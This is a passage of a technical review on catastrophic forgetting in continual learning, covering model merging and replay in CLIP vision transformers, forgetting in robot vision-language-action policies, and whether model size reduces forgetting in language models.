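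Merging combines the weight changes, or task vectors, of copies fine-tuned separately on each task. If fine-tuning is lazy, adding task B's vector τ_B changes the output for an old image x_A by about ∇f(x_A) · τ_B, and the effects of several task vectors add. If fine-tuning is rich, the effect of one vector depends on which others are already in the model. Lazy training would therefore make merging more predictable, but it would prevent interference only if the overlap between ∇f(x_A) and τ_B were also small.

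A direct test would be to fine-tune ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 on the same tasks in the same orders until both had improved equally on each new task. Researchers would record the relative distance the weights moved, the change in features on old images and the gradient overlap between tasks. They could then adjust the output scale or learning rate of each model until the features changed by the same amount in both. If ViT-L/14 forgot less before this adjustment but not after, lazier training would plausibly explain its advantage. If it still forgot less afterwards, the gradient overlaps could show whether its tasks interfere less for another reason.

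## Long task streams and the loss of zero-shot ability

Backward transfer measures forgetting only on the tasks added to the model. A pretrained CLIP model can also classify images from many other datasets, and further training can damage that ability without changing backward transfer. In *C-CLIP*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and then COCO. The model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 47.5% after the first collection and to 23.9% after the second. The accuracy matrix does not include this loss because ImageNet was not one of the added tasks.

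Liu and colleagues trained both the image and text encoders, so the text vectors for ImageNet's classes could also change. The text encoder stayed frozen in the twenty-task merging experiments, which rules out damage from changes to those vectors.

### Learned datasets and held-out datasets

FoMo-in-Flux, the benchmark introduced in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, measures both kinds of loss. Its "knowledge accumulation" is the model's mean accuracy on 41 datasets it trains on, and its "zero-shot retention" is the mean accuracy on 22 datasets it never trains on, including ImageNet, Food101 and MNIST. Both are accuracies, so they show gains or losses only when compared with the pretrained model's scores. Knowledge accumulation also combines how much the model learns and how much it forgets in a single number.

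The default stream shuffles the classes of all 41 datasets and divides them into 20 updates. One update may therefore contain birds, paintings and road signs, whereas each of the twenty CLIP merging tasks is a whole dataset. Longer streams of 50, 100 or 200 updates divide the same classes into smaller groups, so the model is updated more often but has no more to learn.

The total training budget also stays the same. An ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/16 gets 28,400 steps with batches of 512 images, which is 1,420 steps per update in a stream of 20 and 284 in a stream of 100. The budget is the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by peak memory use, so a method that uses more of this budget per step gets fewer steps. Elastic weight consolidation gets only 14 steps per update. With it, the model kept much of its zero-shot accuracy but learned very little, which is unsurprising after so few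 steps.

Each batch normally contains equal shares of new images, images from earlier updates, and pretraining images. Removing the images from earlier updates and splitting the batch between the other two kinds lowered accuracy by 14 points on the learned datasets and by 2.5 on the held-out ones. Cutting the pretraining images to 5% of the batch lowered accuracy on the held-out datasets by only 0.3 points and raised it on the learned ones by 2.2. Replaying images from earlier updates therefore did more for zero-shot accuracy than replaying pretraining data, probably because those updates already cover many kinds of image.

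The order of updates had little effect on the final result as long as each update mixed classes from different datasets. When the stream presented whole datasets one after another, zero-shot accuracy ended at about 62.8%, compared with 64.4% for the random stream.

### Starting weights and deployed weights

*How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (Udandarao, Roth and colleagues, 2024) used this benchmark to study model merging over a stream of updates. The paper later appeared under the same title at the CVPR conference, as Dziadzio, Udandarao and colleagues (2025).

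They varied the starting weights for each update, the weights deployed afterwards and the merging formula. Training can start from the original pretrained model, the latest fine-tuned model or a running average of all models so far. The deployed model can be the latest fine-tuned one, the running average or a fresh merge of every stored model. They tested eight of the nine combinations of starting and deployed weights, leaving out the one that always starts from the pretrained model and deploys only the latest fine-tuned model, which would discard all earlier updates.

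Udandarao and colleagues found that when every copy started from the pretrained model, as in ordinary merging, the merged model learned little over time whichever merging formula they used. They summarise each result by the geometric mean of two accuracies (the square root of their product), one on the learned datasets and one on the held-out datasets.

| Method, 20 updates | Combined score |
|---|---|
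| Best merge of copies trained from the pretrained model | 54.6 |
| The same, with images from earlier updates in training | 58.2 |
| The same, also giving more weight to recent copies | 58.9 |
| Sequential fine-tuning with replay | 59.1 |

Most of the gap came from replay, which fine-tuning used in the first comparison and merging did not. The last difference, 0.2 points, is too small to be meaningful because three runs of one of the merging methods had a standard deviation of 0.96.

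Using the running average both as the starting point and as the deployed model gave the best balance of learning and retention. Across seven merging formulas tried in this arrangement, accuracy on the learned datasets varied no more than it did between repeated runs of one method. The same pattern held when each update was a single dataset.

This seems to conflict with the results of Tang and colleagues, whose projection method beat plain averaging by 4.6 points on twenty tasks. But Udandarao and colleagues did not test that method, and because they used replay, the models they merged shared much of their training data. The choice of merging formula probably matters less for such models.

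### Why the starting point matters

Some arithmetic shows what the starting point changes. Suppose the running average gives 90% of the weight to the old merged model and 10% to the newly trained one. If training starts from the merged model and changes its weights by Δ, the new average is

0.9 × merged + 0.1 × (merged + Δ) = merged + 0.1 × Δ.

Each update thus adds a tenth of its change, and later averaging does not shrink that contribution. If training starts from the pretrained model instead, each new average shrinks all earlier task vectors by 10%. After twenty updates, the most recent task vector is scaled by 0.1 and the oldest by about 0.014. The same kind of dilution lowered accuracy in the merged CLIP models.

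Starting from the pretrained model has a compensating advantage, because it limits how far the merged model can drift. If all the changes had length 1 and were orthogonal, the merged model would stay within about 0.23 of the pretrained weights. If training started from the merged model instead, that distance would reach 0.45 after twenty updates and 1 after a hundred. Real changes are neither orthogonal nor equally long, and updates in longer streams are shorter, but the example suggests why the best starting point could depend on the length of the stream.

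An older approach, proposed by Ilharco and colleagues in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), mixes the fine-tuned weights directly with the pretrained ones. With a single task, the result is the pretrained model plus a fraction a of the task vector, so with a smaller a the model stays closer to its original state but learns less. Repeating this after every update in a long stream would erase the early updates, because each step scales them by a again. With a = 0.5, an update would have less than a thousandth of its strength ten steps later.

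In *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, keeping a running average of the model's weights raised zero-shot accuracy above the pretrained model's during the first updates, and a slight gain remained at the end of the stream. The result was the same whether training started from the merged or the pretrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning learned more but lost zero-shot accuracy.

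### Streams of 50 and 100 updates

With 50 updates, Udandarao and colleagues again got the best combined score when they started each update from the running average and deployed that average. When they started each update from the pretrained model instead, the deployed average had a large early lead but lost it by the end.

The paper contradicts itself about which starting point is best over 100 updates. According to the main text and a figure caption, it is still the running average. The appendix instead ranks the pretrained model first and the running average third, because the running average retains zero-shot ability poorly, although it learns more. The appendix is more specific and fits the arithmetic above, since drift from the pretrained weights builds up when each update starts from the last merged model.

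Udandarao and colleagues used the averaging weight they had tuned for 20 updates, which they note may not suit longer streams. If each new model were given less weight, starting from the running average might again be better at 100 updates. Their results therefore do not establish which starting point is better for long streams in general.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* found that, with ordinary fine-tuning, splitting the same training budget and data into more updates lowered accuracy on both the learned and the held-out datasets. Splitting alone can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, even with replay and no additional data.

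### Protecting zero-shot accuracy without replay

Liu and colleagues' own method, C-CLIP, reduces the damage without storing old images. For each task, it trains a low-rank update and adds half of it to the model. During training, a small extra layer converts the new model's features for an image and its caption. An additional loss pulls the converted features towards the pre-task model's features for the same pair and away from its features for other pairs.

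After training on Flickr30k and COCO, ImageNet accuracy was 61.5% with low-rank updates alone, 45.7% with the extra loss alone and 65.3% with both. With both, it was 60.3% after eight tasks, 7.4 points below its value before training. The best of the five earlier methods tested lost 18.1 points.

*Enhanced Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models with Model Fusion* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ConDU, a more recent method that rebuilds an approximate fine-tuned copy of the model for each task instead of relying on one compromise model. ConDU rebuilds these copies from one combined set of weight changes. For each weight, it adds up the changes from all tasks and keeps the largest change with the same sign as the total. It also stores a mask for each task, which marks the weights where that task's own change had the same sign, and a single scaling number, which restores the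 average size of the task's changes.

For example, suppose task A changes two weights by (2, −1) and task B changes them by (1, 3). Both totals are positive, so ConDU takes the largest positive change for each weight, which gives combined changes of (2, 3). A's mask keeps only the first weight, and its scaling number is 3/2, so its rebuilt changes are (3, 0). B's mask keeps both weights, and its scaling number is 4/5, so its rebuilt changes are (1.6, 2.4). The rebuilt changes are not exact, but they point in roughly the same direction as the originals. When another task arrives, ConDU rebuilds the earlier tasks' changes, combines them with the new task's changes and calculates new masks and scaling numbers.

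A mask needs one bit per weight, so with weights stored at 32 bits, twenty masks would take up less space than one extra copy of the model. Fine-tuning separately for each of twenty tasks would require storing twenty full copies.

If the user knows which task an image belongs to, ConDU uses that task's rebuilt copy. Otherwise, it compares the image's features from the pretrained model with the stored average features of each class it has learned. It then runs the copies for the few tasks with the closest matches and adds their class scores. It uses the same procedure for images from tasks it has not learned yet.

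Gao and colleagues tested ConDU on eleven datasets added one at a time. With full fine-tuning, its final accuracy averaged 87.1%, compared with 89.2% for separate copies and 65.3% for the pretrained model. When ConDU wasn't told the task, it reached 86.4%. Removing the scaling numbers lowered final average accuracy from 87.1% to 77.1%, and accuracy on flowers from 93.4% to 30.3%.

The zero-shot result is good, but the gain is smaller than Gao and colleagues suggest. Accuracy on datasets the model had not yet learned averaged 70.8%, which they describe as 5.5 points above the pretrained model. The 70.8% excludes aircraft, the first dataset in the sequence, while the pretrained model's 65.3% includes its 24.3% on aircraft. On the same ten datasets, the pretrained model averages 69.4%, so the gain is 1.4 points, over 40% of which comes from handwritten digits.

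This measure also cannot replace a held-out test, because it records accuracy on each dataset only until the model learns it. After the eleventh task, no datasets remain to test. The 22 held-out datasets in FoMo-in-Flux can still reveal lost zero-shot ability at the end of the stream.

### What the size comparisons hold fixed

In the earlier FoMo-in-Flux results for ordinary fine-tuning, increasing model size improved retention much more than it improved learning. Udandarao and colleagues compared four sizes, from ViT-S/16 with 62 million parameters to ViT-g/14 with 1.37 billion, and found that merging benefited more from size than fine-tuning did. In the larger models, the running-average method retained at least as much zero-shot ability as both fine-tuning and joint training on all the data. It also learned as much as fine-tuning, which it had not done in the smaller models. They present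 these results mainly as curves, without a table of accuracies for each size.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* states in its summary that the benefit of size holds "even within the same compute budget", but every model in the experiment was trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones used more computation. ViT-L/14 needs about 4.3 times as many operations per image as ViT-B/16. With the same computation as ViT-B/16, it would get about 330 steps per update instead of 1,420, and fewer still after the adjustment for memory.

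Comparing the models at equal computation instead of equal training steps would probably make the larger model's retention look even better. When the same study gave ViT-B/16 a smaller training budget, the model learned slightly less but lost much less zero-shot accuracy. A large model on a tight budget could therefore retain more just because it had trained less. This makes equal steps the fairer basis for measuring forgetting, although a comparison at equal computation is more useful to someone choosing a model to maintain at a given cost.

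Replay also makes the conclusion less certain, because larger models might make better use of the old images in each batch. Liu and colleagues trained three model sizes on Flickr30k and COCO without replay, so their results offer a partial check.

| C-CLIP, after two tasks | Zero-shot ImageNet before, % | Change on ImageNet, points | Change on CIFAR-100, points | Gain in finding COCO captions, points |
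|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 62.6 | −2.6 | −1.6 | +34.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.7 | −2.4 | −2.1 | +32.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.0 | −2.8 | −4.5 | +38.4 |

The last column shows the increase in how often each model ranked a correct caption first for a COCO image. ViT-L/14 learned more than the smaller models, but compared with ViT-B/16 it lost slightly more zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and over twice as much on CIFAR-100. In FoMo-in-Flux, by contrast, size improved retention but not learning.

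However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. To fit ViT-L/14 in memory, Liu and colleagues cut its batches from 1,024 pairs to 256, which means four times as many steps for the same number of passes through the data. C-CLIP's own safeguards also limit forgetting at every size, and the stream has only two tasks. Running FoMo-in-Flux at several model sizes with and without replay, for the same number of steps, would show whether larger models need replay to keep their zero-shot ability.

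## Tests of the size effect in robot policies and language models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Many of them process the images with a vision transformer. Two studies from March 2026 report that large pretrained VLAs forget little. One relied on stored examples of old tasks and the other on a particular way of training, so neither found that size and pretraining alone were enough to keep forgetting low.

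### Replay and pretraining

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* used four sets of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. One set varies the position of a bowl, another the grocery item that goes into a basket, and a third the goal. The fourth, LIBERO-10, mixes scenes and goals. Each model learned the tasks in one set in a fixed order by imitating demonstrations.

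The two pretrained VLAs, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, have about 3 billion parameters each. The three small policies have 15 to 26 million and start from random weights, apart from a frozen text encoder. Half of the training examples for each new task came from a small store of examples from earlier tasks. The table shows NBT, the average drop over all later stages, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over the three less varied sets.

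| Stored examples per task | Pi0 | GR00T | BC-Diffusion | BC-Transformer | BC-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.2% of the data) | 58.3 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 71.0 | 59.7 |
| 100 (2%) | 11.7 | 18.4 | 52.0 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| 1,000 (20%) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 10.2 | 26.2 | 18.9 |

The VLAs needed far less replay than the small policies, but they still needed some. Without replay, Pi0 had an NBT of 69.6 points on the grocery tasks and GR00T had 75.2, and elastic weight consolidation barely helped.

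To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers also trained Pi0 from random weights and from a version pretrained only on images and text. With 1,000 stored examples per task, none of the three versions forgot much. The version without pretraining had an NBT of −3.9 points, but its success rate was only 65.5%, compared with 86.3% for full pretraining. Pretraining reduced forgetting mainly when there was little replay.

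Poor learning probably does not fully explain the low NBT of Pi0 without pretraining. The small BC-Transformer had a similar success rate (67.8%) but an NBT of 19.1 points, so the larger Pi0 forgot less after learning about as well. However, the two models also differ in architecture and training.

### Quick recovery of lost skills

A robot that fails at an old task may still have kept much of what it learned. To test this, the researchers took Pi0's vision-language component after it had learned the next task and retrained on the old task's full dataset. Pi0 regained its earlier peak performance in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps. BC-Transformer needed 33% of the original number on one set of tasks and 136% to 187% on the others.

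Pi0 could also relearn a task quickly because similar tasks share general skills. Hess and colleagues found the same problem with linear probes. The comparison partly controls for this, because the original training also started from a model that had learned the preceding tasks. A stricter control would train Pi0 on the same sequence without that task, then measure how fast it learns the task.

The researchers also combined model components from before and after training on the next task. Using the later vision-language component reduced success on the old task more than using the later action component. Most of the forgetting was therefore in the component that contains the vision transformer, though it also contains a language model.

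### Robot policies of different sizes

The size test used five smaller versions of Pi0, all trained from random weights. Their vision transformers use the architecture of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

| Language and action parts | Vision encoder | Total parameters | NBT, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | ResNet, 0.5 million | 17.5 million | 11.0 |
| 17 million | ViT-B/16, 80 million | 97 million | 6.3 |
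| 17 million | ViT-So400M/14, 400 million | 417 million | 2.6 |
| 250 million | ViT-B/16, 80 million | 330 million | −4.8 |
| 250 million | ViT-So400M/14, 400 million | 650 million | −5.2 |

The fall from 11.0 to 6.3 points (published as 0.110 and 0.063) coincides with both a change from a convolutional network to a vision transformer and a large increase in size. The next step is a better test of size because both encoders are vision transformers with similar patch sizes. Making the encoder five times as large lowers NBT by 3.7 points when the rest of the policy is small, but by only 0.4 points when the rest of the policy is large.

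Total size does not predict the ranking, since the 330-million-parameter policy has a lower NBT than the 417-million one. It therefore matters which part of the network is larger. The study reports no success rates for these five policies, so a low NBT could reflect poor learning. It also doesn't report the spread between runs, but Pi0's NBT typically varied by 1 to 3 points between runs in the main experiments, so the 3.7-point difference is suggestive at best.

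### Reinforcement learning without replay

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) avoided forgetting without storing old examples. They trained the policy with reinforcement learning, which makes the actions from its successful attempts at a task more likely. They also restricted training to low-rank updates, like those Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tested on image classifiers.

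The main model, OpenVLA-OFT, has 7 billion parameters. After a little training on demonstrations, it learned five tasks in sequence from each of three LIBERO sets. NBT, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed, was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 points on the three sets. Average success rose by 7 to 38 points, and success on held-out tasks rose by 3 to 6. A run of thirty tasks also showed little forgetting.

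They then removed one ingredient at a time on the bowl tasks. The "when learned" column is calculated from final success and NBT.

| Version | Success at the start, % | When learned, % | NBT, points | Final success, % | Held-out tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.9 | 81.4 | 0.3 | 81.2 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training on demonstrations | 56.9 | 92.9 | 78.7 | 29.9 | 1.1 |
| No low-rank restriction | 56.9 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
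| 12-million-parameter network | 66.8 | 22.2 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 0.0 |

With supervised training, the 7-billion-parameter model learned each task very well and then lost most of it. Training on earlier tasks had already cut the small network's success on later tasks by 63 points before it was trained on them, so it had little left to forget. Backward transfer does not count this loss, so the small network seems to forget much less than the large model.

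The last row doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the small network is convolutional and lacks the large model's pretraining on images and text.

Hu and colleagues attribute the large model's advantage to its many dimensions, in which updates for different tasks are likely to be nearly orthogonal. For evidence, they calculate a "Fisher energy",

E = Σ f_d g_d² / Σ g_d²,

where g_d is the new task's gradient for weight d and f_d estimates how sensitive the pretraining tasks are to that weight. A high value means that the new task pushes on weights that matter for old abilities. They found 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

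However, they first divide each network's f values by its largest one, which makes the comparison unreliable. Suppose two networks have sensitivities of (4, 2) and (16, 2), and a new task changes only the second weight. The old loss rises equally in both. But after the division, the energies are 0.5 and 0.125, so the second network appears four times safer. A single very sensitive weight could make the large model appear safer in the same way.

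The benefit of low-rank updates does not seem to come from low rank itself. Raising the maximum rank from 32 to 512 increased NBT only from 0.3 to 0.6 points, even though the updates then had almost the same average effective rank as full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning spreads its changes less evenly across layers. At the same learning rate, its updates were also about ten times as large by their measure, so a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the forgetting.

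*RL's Razor* offers an explanation for the third ingredient. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of outputs that the model already produces, while training on demonstrations can push it towards outputs it would almost never have produced. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the shift in output probabilities on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights moved.

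### Physical robots

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, argue that simulations overstate how well VLAs retain skills, because LIBERO's tasks resemble one another and some models may have seen them in pretraining. On physical robots, supervised training of the VLA π0.5 gave a BWT of −81.0 points on five one-armed tasks and −68.6 on five two-armed tasks. Storing 20% of the demonstrations raised BWT to +1.5 and +1.9.

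Replay probably explains most of the contrast with the simulated results. Without replay, Pi0 and GR00T forgot roughly as badly in simulation. On the physical robots, storing just 2% of the demonstrations brought average backward transfer (BWT) to about zero. Zhu and colleagues tested only one model, so their results cannot show whether a larger one would need less replay.

### Language models from 4 to 80 billion parameters

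The broadest evidence against a general size effect comes from language models. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) trained seven models further on legal or medical material and compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, refusals, answer length, formatting and the use of software tools.

In tests of language models, forgetting had no consistent relation to model size, with exceptions such as citing sources correctly, where smaller models lost more. The training method had a clearer effect. In a comparison with matched data and settings, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after supervised training on example answers and 2.7% after training on preferences between answers.

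The size groups also differ in their mix of model families. The large group has a Qwen and a Llama model, and the small group has a Qwen and a Gemma model. The same supervised legal training reduced a measure of verbosity by 39% in Gemma, 36% in Llama and 3% in Qwen, so differences between families could hide a modest size effect or create a false one.

The models also learned different amounts. Supervised training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on a legal benchmark by 9.6% but did not change the 70-billion-parameter model's score. Training the larger model until it improved as much would probably increase its forgetting, if it could improve that much.

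Other results are mixed. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that larger versions of a model consistently forgot less. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost less than the 0.5-billion-parameter version on every language pair. But a survey by Harmon and colleagues lists an earlier study in which forgetting of domain knowledge and reasoning increased with model size.

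### Vision models with 12 and 24 layers

*Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision* (Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2022) reports no significant difference between vision transformers with 12 layers (the depth of ViT-B) and 24 layers (the depth of ViT-L), but the results in its appendix are inconsistent with this.

Each model continued pretraining on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, in five stages. Forgetting was measured by fine-tuning the model on CORe50, a separate dataset of objects, before the first stage and after each stage. The ViT models learned from labels, while the BEiT models learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

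| CORe50 accuracy, % | Before | After five stages | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 12 layers | 90.6 | 77.4 | −13.1 |
| ViT, 24 layers | 93.0 | 87.7 | −5.2 |
| BEiT, 12 layers | 90.2 | 86.5 | −3.7 |
| BEiT, 24 layers | 90.4 | 90.1 | −0.3 |

The larger model lost less in both cases. Measured with a linear probe, the labelled ViT lost 43.7 points with 12 layers and 14.1 with 24. Cossu and colleagues caution that the larger ViT's training was unstable, with accuracy usually peaking after one pass through the data and then falling. They also did not measure how much the vision models learned from iNaturalist, so the larger ones may have lost less because they changed less. These figures are therefore weak evidence for a size effect.

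### Why the results disagree

| Study | One task or stage | What counts as forgetting | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* | A robot skill | Lower success on earlier skills | Imitation, mostly with replay |
| Hu and colleagues | A robot skill | Lower success on earlier skills | Reinforcement learning with low-rank updates |
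| Thede and colleagues | A legal or medical dataset | Worse scores than the original model's | One round, supervised or on preferences |
| Cossu and colleagues | Part of a photograph collection | Lower accuracy on another dataset after fine-tuning on it | Five rounds of further pretraining |

Differences in what the studies measure could explain part of their disagreement. CapTrack counts shorter answers or fewer bullet points as forgetting, but these may only mean that a model has adopted the style of its new training data, and there is little reason to expect larger models to do so less. However, CapTrack also found no consistent size trend in reasoning or multilingual ability, where a change of style is a less convincing explanation. Cossu and colleagues retrain the model before testing it, so they do not count losses that a little fine-tuning can repair. Neither measure is close to backward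 transfer in CLIP, where the model has to classify images from old tasks without retraining.

The range of sizes tested may also matter. The robot and translation comparisons that favour larger models include models with less than a billion parameters. CapTrack starts at 4 billion, and *RL's Razor* found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in models from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Increasing size could therefore help small models but make little difference beyond a certain point. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that limited capacity sets a minimum level of forgetting even with replay, which is one reason to expect some benefit from size. However, a large model may already be well above the size at which that limit matters.

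Giving every model size the same amount of training can also produce a misleading size effect. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) trained language models of different sizes on the same amount of new text. Those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters seemed to forget very little at first, but forgetting appeared when they were trained longer. They had retained more because they had not yet learned enough from the new text. This explanation is less likely for the CLIP results. Tang and colleagues also trained every size for the same number of steps, but their separately fine-tuned ViT-L/14 copies were more accurate on the new tasks than the smaller models' copies.
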